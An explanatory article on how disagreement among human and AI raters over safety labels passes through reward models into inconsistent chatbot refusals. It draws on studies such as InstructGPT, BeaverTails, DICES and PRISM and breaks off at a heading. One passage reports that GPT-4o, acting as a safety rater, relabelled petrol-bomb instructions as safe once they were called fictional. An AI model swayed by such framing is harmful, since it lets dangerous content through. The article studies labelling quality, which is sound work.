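# Disagreement among raters over safety labels as a cause of inconsistent AI rulings

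## How safety labels are made and how they reach a model's behaviour

AI companies train their chatbots partly on human judgements. They pay raters (also called annotators or labellers) to read a model's responses and record whether each one is safe or unsafe, toxic or not, or better or worse than another. Each recorded judgement is a safety label. Developers use these labels in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers most requests, hedges on some and refuses a few. Each decision to answer, hedge or refuse under the developer's rules is a ruling.

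Even careful raters can disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first papers to apply the method to language models, reported significant disagreement even among raters who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent. Many of the comparisons had no clear right answer. Training still requires a target, so developers merge the raters' judgements or use only one person's. If this hides a real ambiguity, the model might later give contradictory rulings on similar requests. That link is hard to establish because models are inconsistent for other reasons too.

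### One question about a painkiller

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day before it becomes dangerous. Parents and carers ask this, and occasionally so does someone who means to hurt themselves. The developer's safety policy (the written rules on which outputs count as unacceptable) might tell raters that general health information is acceptable and that help with self-harm is not. Both rules are relevant here, but they don't settle whether the chatbot should answer.

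To get labels, the developer has the model write several responses. One might give the dose limit printed on the packet and a warning, another might send the user to a pharmacist, and a third might decline to answer and give a crisis line number. A rater then says which is best.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors labelled responses for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. A contractor ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, so one ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response gave harmful advice.

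An early version of the labelling form had another box, "potentially harmful". The team dropped it because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. The painkiller question has the same difficulty, because the same sentence protects one reader and endangers another, and the rater knows nothing about either. The instructions also changed between phases. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could prefer the packet limit in one phase and the crisis line in the other.

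A more recent report, Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) for the news outlet 404 Media, describes the hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and rate the replies. A reviewer first summarises what the user wanted, then critiques several replies and scores each from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* adds that the scale runs from unacceptable to hard to improve, and that reviewers look harder at medical, legal or financial answers that give no sources. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* relays one contractor's complaint that the guidelines keep changing and are often self-contradictory. That is one worker's impression of a related job, since Project Lily grades the quality and tone of replies and other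 people do the safety checks. Still, two raters who learned the rules in different weeks could both be following them and disagree.

Size matters here as well. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small on purpose, because close communication is easier with a few dozen people. OpenAI's projects can now include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, obtained. The same article quotes a contractor who has worked for various AI companies and who either rates at random or deliberately picks the worst response. (This person doubted that it made much difference, with hundreds of others rating too.)

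### From label to score to ruling

Suppose three raters compare the packet-limit response with the crisis-line response, and two of them prefer the crisis line. Under majority vote, the most common form of aggregation, the dataset records "crisis line better" and the third rater's view is not recorded. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, developers currently train on the majority label and filter out or down-weight items with high disagreement, and the resulting score doesn't show whether the judgement was contested. They say this practice assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that merging the ratings recovers the true signal when raters differ.

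For InstructGPT, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each because of cost, so there was no vote to merge. Contractors who disagreed could still label similar items differently, but nobody could count the disagreement by comparing labels on the same item. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that several labels per example would have helped them find where their contractors disagreed, and so where a single model could not match all of them.

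The labels next go to a reward model. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that statisticians also apply to sports teams and chess players. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

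Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

Training starts from the raters' recorded choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the formula assigns to the choice the rater made. If the crisis-line response currently scores 2 points above the packet-limit response and the label favours the crisis-line response, the penalty $-\log P$ is about 0.13. If the label favours the packet-limit response, the penalty is about 2.1, and training pulls the two scores together. The formula does not include who the rater was, which version of the guidelines applied or how close the vote was.

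The language model then writes responses to many prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the starting model keeps it from producing strange text that scores well.

Training gives the model a set of tendencies rather than a table of verdicts. When someone asks the painkiller question in new words, the model rules by extrapolating from responses that scored well on similar prompts, so a label on one borderline case may affect rulings on many others.

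### Where AI raters do the work

Language models now do part of the raters' job. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of responses using a list of written principles, and its choices replace human judgments of harmlessness. Developers also use AI raters to grade responses in safety tests and to check live conversations against a policy. The later steps are much the same, since a reward model can learn from an AI rater's choices as it does from a person's.

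People are still part of the process. OpenAI uses thousands of contractors, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review as well. OpenAI forbids its contractors to use AI for their work, but Cox found that several had lost their jobs for doing so, and one colleague said such dismissals happened all the time. A collection of "human" labels therefore probably includes an unknown share of machine ones. That would distort any measure of agreement, possibly by inflating it, because raters who paste the same item into the same chatbot will tend to give the same answer.

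### What counts as an inconsistent ruling

Rulings are inconsistent if they differ on the same case, or on cases that differ only in ways that don't matter under the policy. If the policy treats children's doses separately, a model that answers a question about an adult's dose but hedges about a toddler's is applying the policy. But if the policy gives no weight to phrasing, a user who asks for the "upper limit" and one who asks "how much is too much" should get the same ruling.

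Some cases fall in between. If a user claims to be a nurse and the policy doesn't mention professions, whether that user should get the same ruling as everyone else depends on how one reads the policy. An ambiguous policy therefore makes it harder to tell whether a model has been inconsistent. A model can also be consistent without being right, for example if it refused every question about medicines and so was of no use to the parent.

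Three sorts of inconsistency come up in the research, and each needs its own test.

- Repeated answers by one model. A tester sends the identical prompt many times and counts the rulings. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, so a model that leans only slightly towards refusing will answer on some runs and refuse on others.
- Answers to near-identical cases. The tester changes something the policy treats as irrelevant, such as the wording or the brand of painkiller, and looks for a changed ruling. Contradictory labels on equivalent items would most plainly show up here.
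- Answers by models trained under the same rules. A developer trains two models on one policy, perhaps with different raters or simply in successive versions, and compares their rulings. Each model may be steady on its own and still contradict the other.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a model that always answers the "upper limit" wording and always refuses the "how much is too much" wording will seem perfectly consistent to a tester who only repeats prompts.

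There is some early, indirect evidence on how models trained on different raters compare. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The drop of less than three points suggests that the reward models hadn't merely memorised the habits of particular people. This is weak evidence about borderline safety cases, though, because the averages cover all sorts of requests, most of them for story-writing, brainstorming and the like, and a small average change could hide a large one on the few prompts near the edge of the policy.

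### Agreement beyond chance

Papers on labelling often report the percentage of items on which raters agree, which can be very misleading when unsafe items are rare. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 responses. They both mark the same 5 as unsafe and the same 80 as safe. Only the first rater marks another 7 as unsafe, and only the second marks the remaining 8 as unsafe. The raters agree on 85 of the 100 responses, but on only 5 of the 20 that at least one of them marked unsafe.

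Now consider how often they would agree with no shared judgement at all. The first rater marked 12 items unsafe and the second marked 13. If each had scattered that many "unsafe" marks at random, both would say "unsafe" on 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.6% of items, and both would say "safe" on 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.6%. Expected agreement is therefore about 78%. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, asks how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

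$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.7812}{1 - 0.7812} \approx 0.31$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. A cruder check leads to the same conclusion. At least one of the two raters called 20 items unsafe, and they agreed on only 5 of those. Almost all of the 85% agreement came from responses that both raters called safe.

Kappa depends on how common each label is. If the raters had agreed on the same 85% of items but each had marked half of the responses unsafe, expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. A lower kappa on a dataset with few unsafe items than on a balanced one may therefore be weak evidence that its raters were less careful. No evidence supports the verbal scales that call a kappa of 0.31 "fair". Cohen's kappa handles only two raters, so researchers with larger panels use related measures such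 as Fleiss' kappa.

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, a rate its makers described as quite high. If the task were a simple choice between two responses, each equally likely to be picked, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The raters therefore got slightly under half of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is a rough indication of how much disagreement the dataset contained.

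### How a majority vote can contradict itself

Settling disagreement by vote works well when nearly all raters would give the same label, but badly when raters are closely divided.

Suppose 60% of the raters a company might hire would call the packet-limit response unsafe. The company draws three of them at random, each judges independently, and the majority verdict becomes the label. The chance that exactly two say "safe" is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 0.288, and the chance that all three do is 0.4³, or 0.064. About 35% of such panels would therefore label the response safe, even though most of the raters in the pool would call it unsafe.

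Suppose the same response enters the dataset a second time, attached to a question that differs only in wording, and a new panel of three judges it. The two panels give opposite labels with probability 2 × 0.352 × 0.648, or about 46%. If 95% of the rater population would say "unsafe", that probability falls to about 1.4%.

Adding raters makes labels on close cases only modestly more consistent. If 60% of raters favour one label and the majority vote decides, two equivalent cases get opposite labels 48% of the time with one rater each, 46% with three, 43% with five and 39% with nine.

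The calculation assumes that different people judge the two cases. If the same three people judged both and kept the same views, the labels would match. But with thousands of contractors drawing tasks from a common pool, the same three would get both cases only by chance.

The merged data records an "unsafe" that nearly every rater would have endorsed in the same way as one that depended on who was working that day. The individual votes would have given some indication of the difference. When 60% of raters would call an item unsafe, two out of three "unsafe" labels rest on a two-to-one split, compared with about one in seven when 95% would. A reward model trained on the merged labels gets no information about how close the vote was from any single item, though it may learn something about it from many similar items with conflicting labels.

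Even a full record of the votes would not show why a rater dissented. A rater may have misread the task, the policy's wording may allow two readings, or the raters may disagree about what is harmful.

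## Why raters disagreed about 350 chatbot conversations

Published agreement rates for safety datasets depend heavily on what the raters had to decide. BeaverTails, from Peking University, holds some 334,000 safety labels for just under 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 60.91% of the time when ranking responses by harmfulness. About 55% of the safety labels were "unsafe", so raters labelling at random in that proportion would agree 51% of the time, and 81.68% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.63. If the rankings come down to choices between two responses, chance agreement is 50%, and 60.91% is little more than a fifth of the way from there to perfect agreement. Reward models learn from comparisons like these, so their scores depend on the labels that raters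 agreed on less.

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 1,725 prompts and responses for the test set of WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing moderation tools. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72 on whether the response was a refusal, 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the response was harmful. Judging harm requires raters to consider consequences, while they can usually recognise a refusal just by reading the response.

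In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students later relabelled 1,275 WildGuardMix prompts without seeing the original labels. The label stayed the same for 72.5% of the prompts, while 15.2% went from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The researchers had picked prompts that their classifiers rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful, so these rates aren't typical of the dataset. Machines also supplied most of the original training labels, so the changes don't purely reflect disagreement between people. When Rao and colleagues had people check 500 items, GPT-4's labels for prompt harm matched the people's vote on 92% of them. Together, the two checks suggest that disagreement is concentrated near the edge of the policy.

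Agreement among the students, measured on the 225 prompts that more than one of them labelled, had a kappa of 0.55. Ferrao and colleagues point out that most of their disagreements were a single step on a four-point scale. But the step from "uncertain safe" to "uncertain harmful" flips the label that a classifier trains on.

### The raters and their task

To find out why people disagree, a researcher needs many more than three people to rate the same item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset with that many raters, called Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety (DICES). In the part known as DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The median rating took two minutes, and at that pace all 350 would take one person nearly twelve hours.

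The conversations are short exchanges with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, in which people tried to provoke an unsafe reply. About 22% of them concern race and 14% politics. Aroyo and colleagues chose them so that earlier labels were evenly divided between safe and unsafe, so the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to how much raters would disagree about ordinary chatbot traffic.

Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy on polarising topics and endorsements. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall label for the conversation was "unsafe". If they gave no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the label was "unsure". Raters were instructed to judge only the chatbot's last message and to treat the rest as context.

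After the rating was finished, Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for poor-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the remaining 104, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The split varied widely between conversations, and Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) print some examples in *Annotation alignment*. They filtered raters less strictly and kept 112.

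The last column of the table gives the chance that at least two of three randomly drawn raters would choose "unsafe", calculated from these splits using the panel arithmetic in the previous section.

| The chatbot's last reply | Raters who marked it unsafe | Chance that a panel of three would |
|---|---|---|
| Said that, in its opinion, a marriage between siblings was not incest | 77.7% | 87% |
| Recommended tea for a cough | 63.4% | 70% |
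| Could not find a good joke about white people and asked the user for one | 47.3% | 46% |
| Asked what the Holocaust was, after the user complained about hearing of it | 45.5% | 43% |
| Said that it was not a politician, when pressed on why it was a Republican | 8.0% | 2% |

Even when most raters agree that a reply is unsafe, they may disagree about why. In the sibling case, 60.7% called the reply harmful, 35.7% ticked the category for polarising topics and endorsements, and 27.7% called it misinformation. A developer who kept only the overall label would not learn which rule the reply broke.

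These splits are fairly stable. Movva and colleagues divided the 112 raters into random halves, calculated the share of each half that marked each conversation unsafe, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of shares. A typical single rater's labels correlated with the average of all raters at only 0.51. One person's label is therefore a poor predictor of the group's average, but another group of 56 would be divided over much the same conversations. Carelessness alone wouldn't produce this pattern, but a misreading shared by many raters would, so the result doesn't prove that the dissenters understood the task.

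Google's own safety specialists, who write the guidelines for raters, also labelled every conversation. One expert gave each label and a pool of five verified it. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

### Working out a rater's rules from labels alone

The obvious way to learn why raters disagree is to ask them. This makes labelling slower and dearer, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often give reasons for a decision that had little to do with how they reached it. Written explanations from AI raters are open to a similar doubt. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a study by researchers from Apple and Harvard, instead infer each rater's rules from the labels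 that the rater has already given. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model. (Jury learning, an earlier method, also models raters one by one, but in order to choose whose judgement should count.)

The method starts with a list of concepts, which are things a text may or may not contain. For BeaverTails, GPT-4o read the dataset and listed words and phrases relevant to safety. The researchers discarded near-duplicates and grouped the rest into 483 concepts, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". The DICES list has 54 concepts. Because DICES raters were supposed to judge the reply and not the user, the researchers added concepts for what each party was doing, such as "user: seeking validation or permission" or "model: changing the subject".

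Another language model then marks which concepts each conversation contains, such as a mention of weapons, without judging whether they are harmful. All raters share the same marks, so any difference between two raters' models should come from how those people weighed the same facts.

Next comes a simple model for each rater, which predicts that rater's labels from the concepts. Oesterling and colleagues use two kinds. One gives every concept a weight and predicts

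$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots)}}$$

where $c_1$ is 1 if the first concept is present and 0 if it isn't, $w_1$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant that sets the starting point. No weight may be negative. A text therefore starts out as safe, and concepts can only count against it. In the model of GPT-4o's labels on BeaverTails, "weaponry" has a weight of 1.33 and "substance use" one of 0.02.

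The other kind is a list of rules, and a text is unsafe if it matches any of them. For example, a text is unsafe if it contains weaponry, or if it contains both "substances" and "drug consumption methods". Here too, no rule makes a text safer. The reasoning is that people call a text unsafe because of something in it, but don't call it safe because it mentions restaurants.

Finally, the researchers build the same kind of model from the experts' labels and compare its list of rules with the rater's. Any rule that appears only in the rater's list may explain why the rater and the experts disagreed.

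### How far to trust the inferred rules

Oesterling and colleagues claim accuracy above 80% on labels from AI raters in their abstract, which is a little generous. They tested the method on five AI raters, and on the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons the models predicted between 71% and 83% of held-out labels correctly, depending on the rater and the kind of model. On WildGuardMix the range was 74% to 80%. Accuracy can also overstate how well a model performs when unsafe texts are in the minority. On WildGuardMix the rule lists caught only 48% to 62% of the texts that the AI raters had called unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues report no accuracy for the individual people in DICES, whose supposed rules matter most here.

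A better test of the comparison step used two artificial raters with known differences. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as "Alice", who treats anything about weapons as safe, and then as "Bob", who does the same for drugs. Working only from the labels, the method produced a model of Alice with no weapons concepts and one of Bob with no drug concepts. Subtracting Bob's model from Alice's left only drug concepts, and the reverse subtraction left only weapons concepts. So the method can find a disagreement when it is large, clear-cut and matches concepts already on the list, but human raters rarely differ so neatly.

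The team also tested whether the concepts caused the labels. They had GPT-4o edit texts that an AI rater had called unsafe to remove the concepts responsible, then asked the rater to label them again. The new label matched the model's prediction for most of the edited texts. However, some edits changed nothing that should affect the label. In one case, GPT-4o left instructions for making a petrol bomb unchanged and added a note calling the description fictional, and its own label as a rater went from unsafe to safe.

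Some inferred rules are plainly by-products of the data. One rule inferred for GPT-4o on WildGuardMix is that any text mentioning vaccination is unsafe. GPT-4o presumably doesn't follow this rule, and the few vaccination texts in the dataset were probably mostly misinformation. Rules inferred for a human rater from 350 conversations could be by-products too, because a hostile user and an evasive reply often appear together in those conversations.

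### Three patterns in the disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues compared individual raters in DICES with the experts and found three patterns of disagreement. In each, the experts called the reply safe and some raters called it unsafe.

Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was harmless. The instructions had told them to judge only the reply, so the researchers class this as an operational failure, meaning the rater misunderstood or misperformed the task. The remedy is clearer instructions, training and quality control. The mistake is understandable, since Ji and colleagues told the BeaverTails crowdworkers to judge the question and answer as a whole. It may also affect published reference labels. In WildGuardMix, a plain refusal to provide the script of an unaired *Game of Thrones* episode has the label "unsafe",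 as does a plain refusal to share gossip about Madonna's Pilates trainer. A refusal is hardly unsafe, so those labels seem to describe the request.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. They seem to have felt that letting a harmful remark pass meant accepting it. The policy didn't specify whether changing the subject is an adequate reply, and Oesterling and colleagues treat this as policy ambiguity, where the wording allows more than one reading. The policy's owners can fix it by deciding whether such a reply is adequate and adding that decision to the policy.

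A third group of raters marked replies unsafe because the chatbot had asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. LaMDA did this often, in a friendly and noncommittal way. Raters could read such a question as a harmless request for clarification or as an invitation to carry on. The policy didn't specify how to label these questions, so the researchers count this as ambiguity as well.

The remaining source of disagreement in the scheme is value pluralism, meaning that raters hold different views of what is harmful. Better training or wording won't remove it. A developer has to decide how far to accommodate the different views, and should probably do so openly.

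In practice it's hard to tell pluralism from ambiguity. Suppose a developer settles the deflection question by adding a sentence to the policy that allows the chatbot to change the subject. Raters who had only been unsure would now agree. A rater who thinks silence in response to racism does harm would either keep marking such replies unsafe or follow the rule while disagreeing with it. The new sentence would also favour one view of deflection. Oesterling and colleagues make this point using a line from a published AI constitution, under which outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any clarification of those words has to favour someone's understanding of them.

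One could separate the two by rewriting the policy, collecting labels again and seeing how much disagreement was left. Oesterling and colleagues leave that for future work, and they acknowledge that their method reveals what raters disagree about but not why. Consider one of the conversations in Movva and colleagues, where a user declares white people the best race and the chatbot answers, "That's a bold statement." About 35% of raters marked this unsafe. Some may have been judging the user, some may have thought the policy required a rebuttal, and some may have thought a rebuttal was right whatever the policy required. All of them would have left the same label. (A rater may also answer differently on another day, which a single pass through the conversations can't detect.)

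Judging whether a rater misread the policy also requires knowing its wording, but Aroyo and colleagues did not release the full guidelines. Movva and colleagues found 27 conversations that most raters labeled unsafe and GPT-4 labeled safe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given mild advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter, such as the tea for a cough. The raters were following the guidelines if those warned against giving advice, and otherwise were applying their own standard.

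Oesterling and colleagues used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work. Some of the operational failures may therefore come from people whom ordinary quality control would have removed. Movva and colleagues removed only 11 raters, for almost always disagreeing with the majority, but that criterion could also exclude a careful person with unusual views.

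The three patterns also leave most of the gap between crowd and experts unexplained. They describe raters who were stricter than the experts because they had extra reasons to say "unsafe", so they can't explain why the crowd's majority was more lenient on 30% of the conversations, or about 105 of the 350. The experts may have known the policy better, or the crowd may have found it too strict.

### What majority vote removed

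In the Holocaust example, 51 of the 112 raters marked the reply unsafe, and a majority vote would leave all 51 out of the record. This would lose precision even if they were a random sample of the pool. If they came mostly from one part of the population, the vote would also decide whose standard applied.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for such patterns by taking the majority label within each demographic group, building a model from it and comparing the groups' rules. Millennials, unlike raters from Generation X or older, had a rule against replies that were kind and changed the subject when the user had presented a falsehood as fact. This rule applied to a conversation in which the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot spoke warmly of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. College-educated raters labeled the advice to drink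 tea for a cough unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less labeled it safe.

The researchers then asked how much of the disagreement between two groups these distinctive rules account for. For groups A and B they calculate

$$\text{URC}(A,B) = \frac{\text{conversations in the denominator that only A's distinctive rules flag}}{\text{conversations that A calls unsafe and B calls safe}}$$

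A score of 0 means the distinctive rules explain none of the disagreement, and 1 means they explain all of it. The scores were generally above zero, but they were low for white raters, whose distinctive rules often just redescribed conversations on which both groups agreed. The researchers seem to have calculated the scores on the same conversations that produced the rules, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

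For most groups, there were rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe and the overall majority called safe. These rules accounted for the smallest share of the group's dissent among women, white raters, Generation Z and people with college degrees. Oesterling and colleagues' explanation is that these are the largest groups in their categories, so the overall vote already reflects their views. That is plausible for Generation Z, which made up 56 of the 123 raters. It is a weak explanation for women and white raters, because Aroyo and colleagues report 62 women and 61 men, and 30 white raters and 29 Black raters.

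The proposed fix is to add the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's list, so that the combined model flags whatever any group finds harmful. This would keep some of the dissent that perspectivists want datasets to preserve, but only where a group is stricter than the majority. No rule can make a text count as safer, so a group that finds the majority too strict can't register its disagreement. An earlier analysis of DICES, cited by Movva and colleagues, found that white men were more likely than others to rate conversations safe. The combined standard would omit their dissent and become stricter with every group a developer added.

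Majority vote within a group, like any majority vote, also hides how close the vote was. There were 36 Millennials and 31 raters from Generation X or older. If 19 Millennials and 15 older raters objected to a reply, the two groups would get opposite labels, although the shares objecting were 53% and 48%. A difference between two group labels may therefore depend on the votes of a few people.

Movva and colleagues found evidence that individuals vary widely within groups. They measured the correlation between each rater's labels and GPT-4's ratings. If race and gender explained much of the variation, these correlations should have varied less within a group than across all raters. The standard deviation was 0.107 for the whole pool, while within the ten groups it ranged from 0.075 among Latina women to 0.132 among Asian men, so some groups varied more than the whole pool.

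This evidence is indirect, because two raters can match GPT-4 equally well and still disagree about particular conversations. The groups were also small, averaging about eleven people. None differed significantly from a random set of raters in how well it matched GPT-4, but Movva and colleagues stress that the data could not have detected a moderate difference. The results suggest that groups differ on average in how readily they call a reply unsafe, but that a developer who knows a rater's race and gender can predict little about how that person will label a given conversation. Oesterling and colleagues also warn against using their group findings to predict individual decisions.

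### AI raters disagree as well

Language models also disagree when they replace human raters. Oesterling and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three models from the Qwen family label the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails. Each pair of these AI raters, even pairs from the same developer, disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. The models split almost evenly on samples about how to make a floor slippery, where to buy a term paper and what a cartel pays its drug couriers.

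The researchers gave the AI raters no safety policy and prompted them only to label each text safe or unsafe, so the disagreements reflect the models' default notions of safety. A written policy might have reduced the disagreements, or produced different ones where its wording was vague.

Oesterling and colleagues infer from this result that human raters probably disagree more often, since other research has found that AI raters disagree less than human raters do on safety tasks. They estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the BeaverTails data, or 10% to 20% of the roughly 30,000 pairs in the dataset's first release. This is an inference, since nobody relabelled the data. It applies a rate from five language models that had no policy to crowdworkers who had guidelines and a quality-control department, and it extends a result about drugs and weapons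 to all 14 of the dataset's harm categories.

The human figures from Ji and colleagues are a better basis. In the larger release, where several crowdworkers judged each pair, they disagreed on safety 18.3% of the time, which is within the range for the AI raters. In the first release, only one crowdworker judged each pair. If the same rate held there, a second person's labels would differ on about 5,500 pairs. The estimate may well be about right, at least for a dataset with one rater per item.

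## When the same rater gives different answers

Suppose a hundred people each judge a chatbot's reply once, and 60 call it unsafe. Perhaps those 60 would always call it unsafe and the other 40 never would, or perhaps all hundred are unsure and each would call it unsafe six times out of ten. One round of labelling would produce about the same split in both cases. The steady splits that Movva and colleagues found in DICES don't show which is true, because two random halves of a large pool would match closely either way.

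To tell the two pools apart, someone has to ask the same people again. Everyone in the first pool would repeat their answer, while each person in the second would repeat theirs only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Labelling projects have rarely asked raters twice. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports no earlier hate-speech project that checked whether raters agreed with themselves.

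Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should run such checks before deciding how to combine labels, because many labels may not record a settled view.

### Four kinds of rating

Their argument starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their two sets of answers were often barely related. Many seemed to have no opinion but gave one anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate are the same fact, but they lead people to different choices.

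Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories, each with its own warning sign.

- A non-attitude says nothing about what the rater values. The test is to show the same item again later. If the scores differ wildly and the item gives no reason to have a view, the researchers would drop the rating or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference carries some information, because the rater did weigh real considerations, but different wording might have brought others to mind. The test is to reword the item without changing its meaning. The remedy is to ask the question more carefully.
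- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example from a confusing scale or a rater who didn't read the reply. Changing the order of the items exposes some of these, and the developer should then fix the form or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference survives these tests and fits the rater's answers to related items. It may still waver a little.

A rater who always reads the policy in the same unusual way, such as by taking "helpful" to mean "informative", will pass all of these tests. The tests therefore can't detect most of the policy ambiguity described in the previous section.

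### Identical replies in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the instructions steered some conversations towards values or controversy. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it. The highest-scoring model then continued alone and gave two replies at every turn. Participants had no guidelines on what made a reply good. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider is more demanding than a simple choice and adds some noise to each person's scores.

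Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored near-identical material twice. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart, and found 136 such pairs out of 683, or about 20%.

This figure is hard to interpret. In 70 of the 136 pairs, the user's message was identical but the replies differed, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two counts. With so many pairs, most are probably different replies to the same message. The claim that a typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of their similar pairs seems to rest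 on this larger set, so it deserves little weight.

The researchers then kept only inconsistent pairs in which the message, the reply and the model were the same. That left 44 pairs, which they classified by hand.

| Subject of the exchange | Pairs | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
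| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

In the most striking example of a non-attitude, one rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In an example of a constructed preference, one person scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. One artifact was a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's message.

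All 25 non-attitudes concern greetings, thanks or facts. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that missing preferences are a particular problem for value judgements, but only four of the inconsistent pairs involve values, and they classified none of those as non-attitudes. Their method partly produced the pattern in the table, because they classified pairs partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable view about that sort of content. They also examined only inconsistent pairs, so, as they acknowledge, the 57% that are non-attitudes can't be taken as a rate for ratings in general.

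Many of the 44 may come from identical replies shown side by side. From the second turn on, a PRISM rater scored two replies from the same model, and a model answering a simple message will sometimes write the same thing twice. Some of the published examples look like this. In one, a rater thanked the chatbot for its advice and gave 100 and 50 to the same reply, which mentioned tips on investing. That exchange is unlikely to have happened word for word in two separate conversations. If both copies were on the screen together, the rater may have noticed they were the same and moved only one slider. A score of exactly 50 appears in four of the nine PRISM examples that the paper prints, which would fit a slider that started in the middle. The difference in scores would then come from the design of the form rather than a change of mind. Even ratings made at separate times were probably close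 together, since the whole task took 70 minutes on average.

### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

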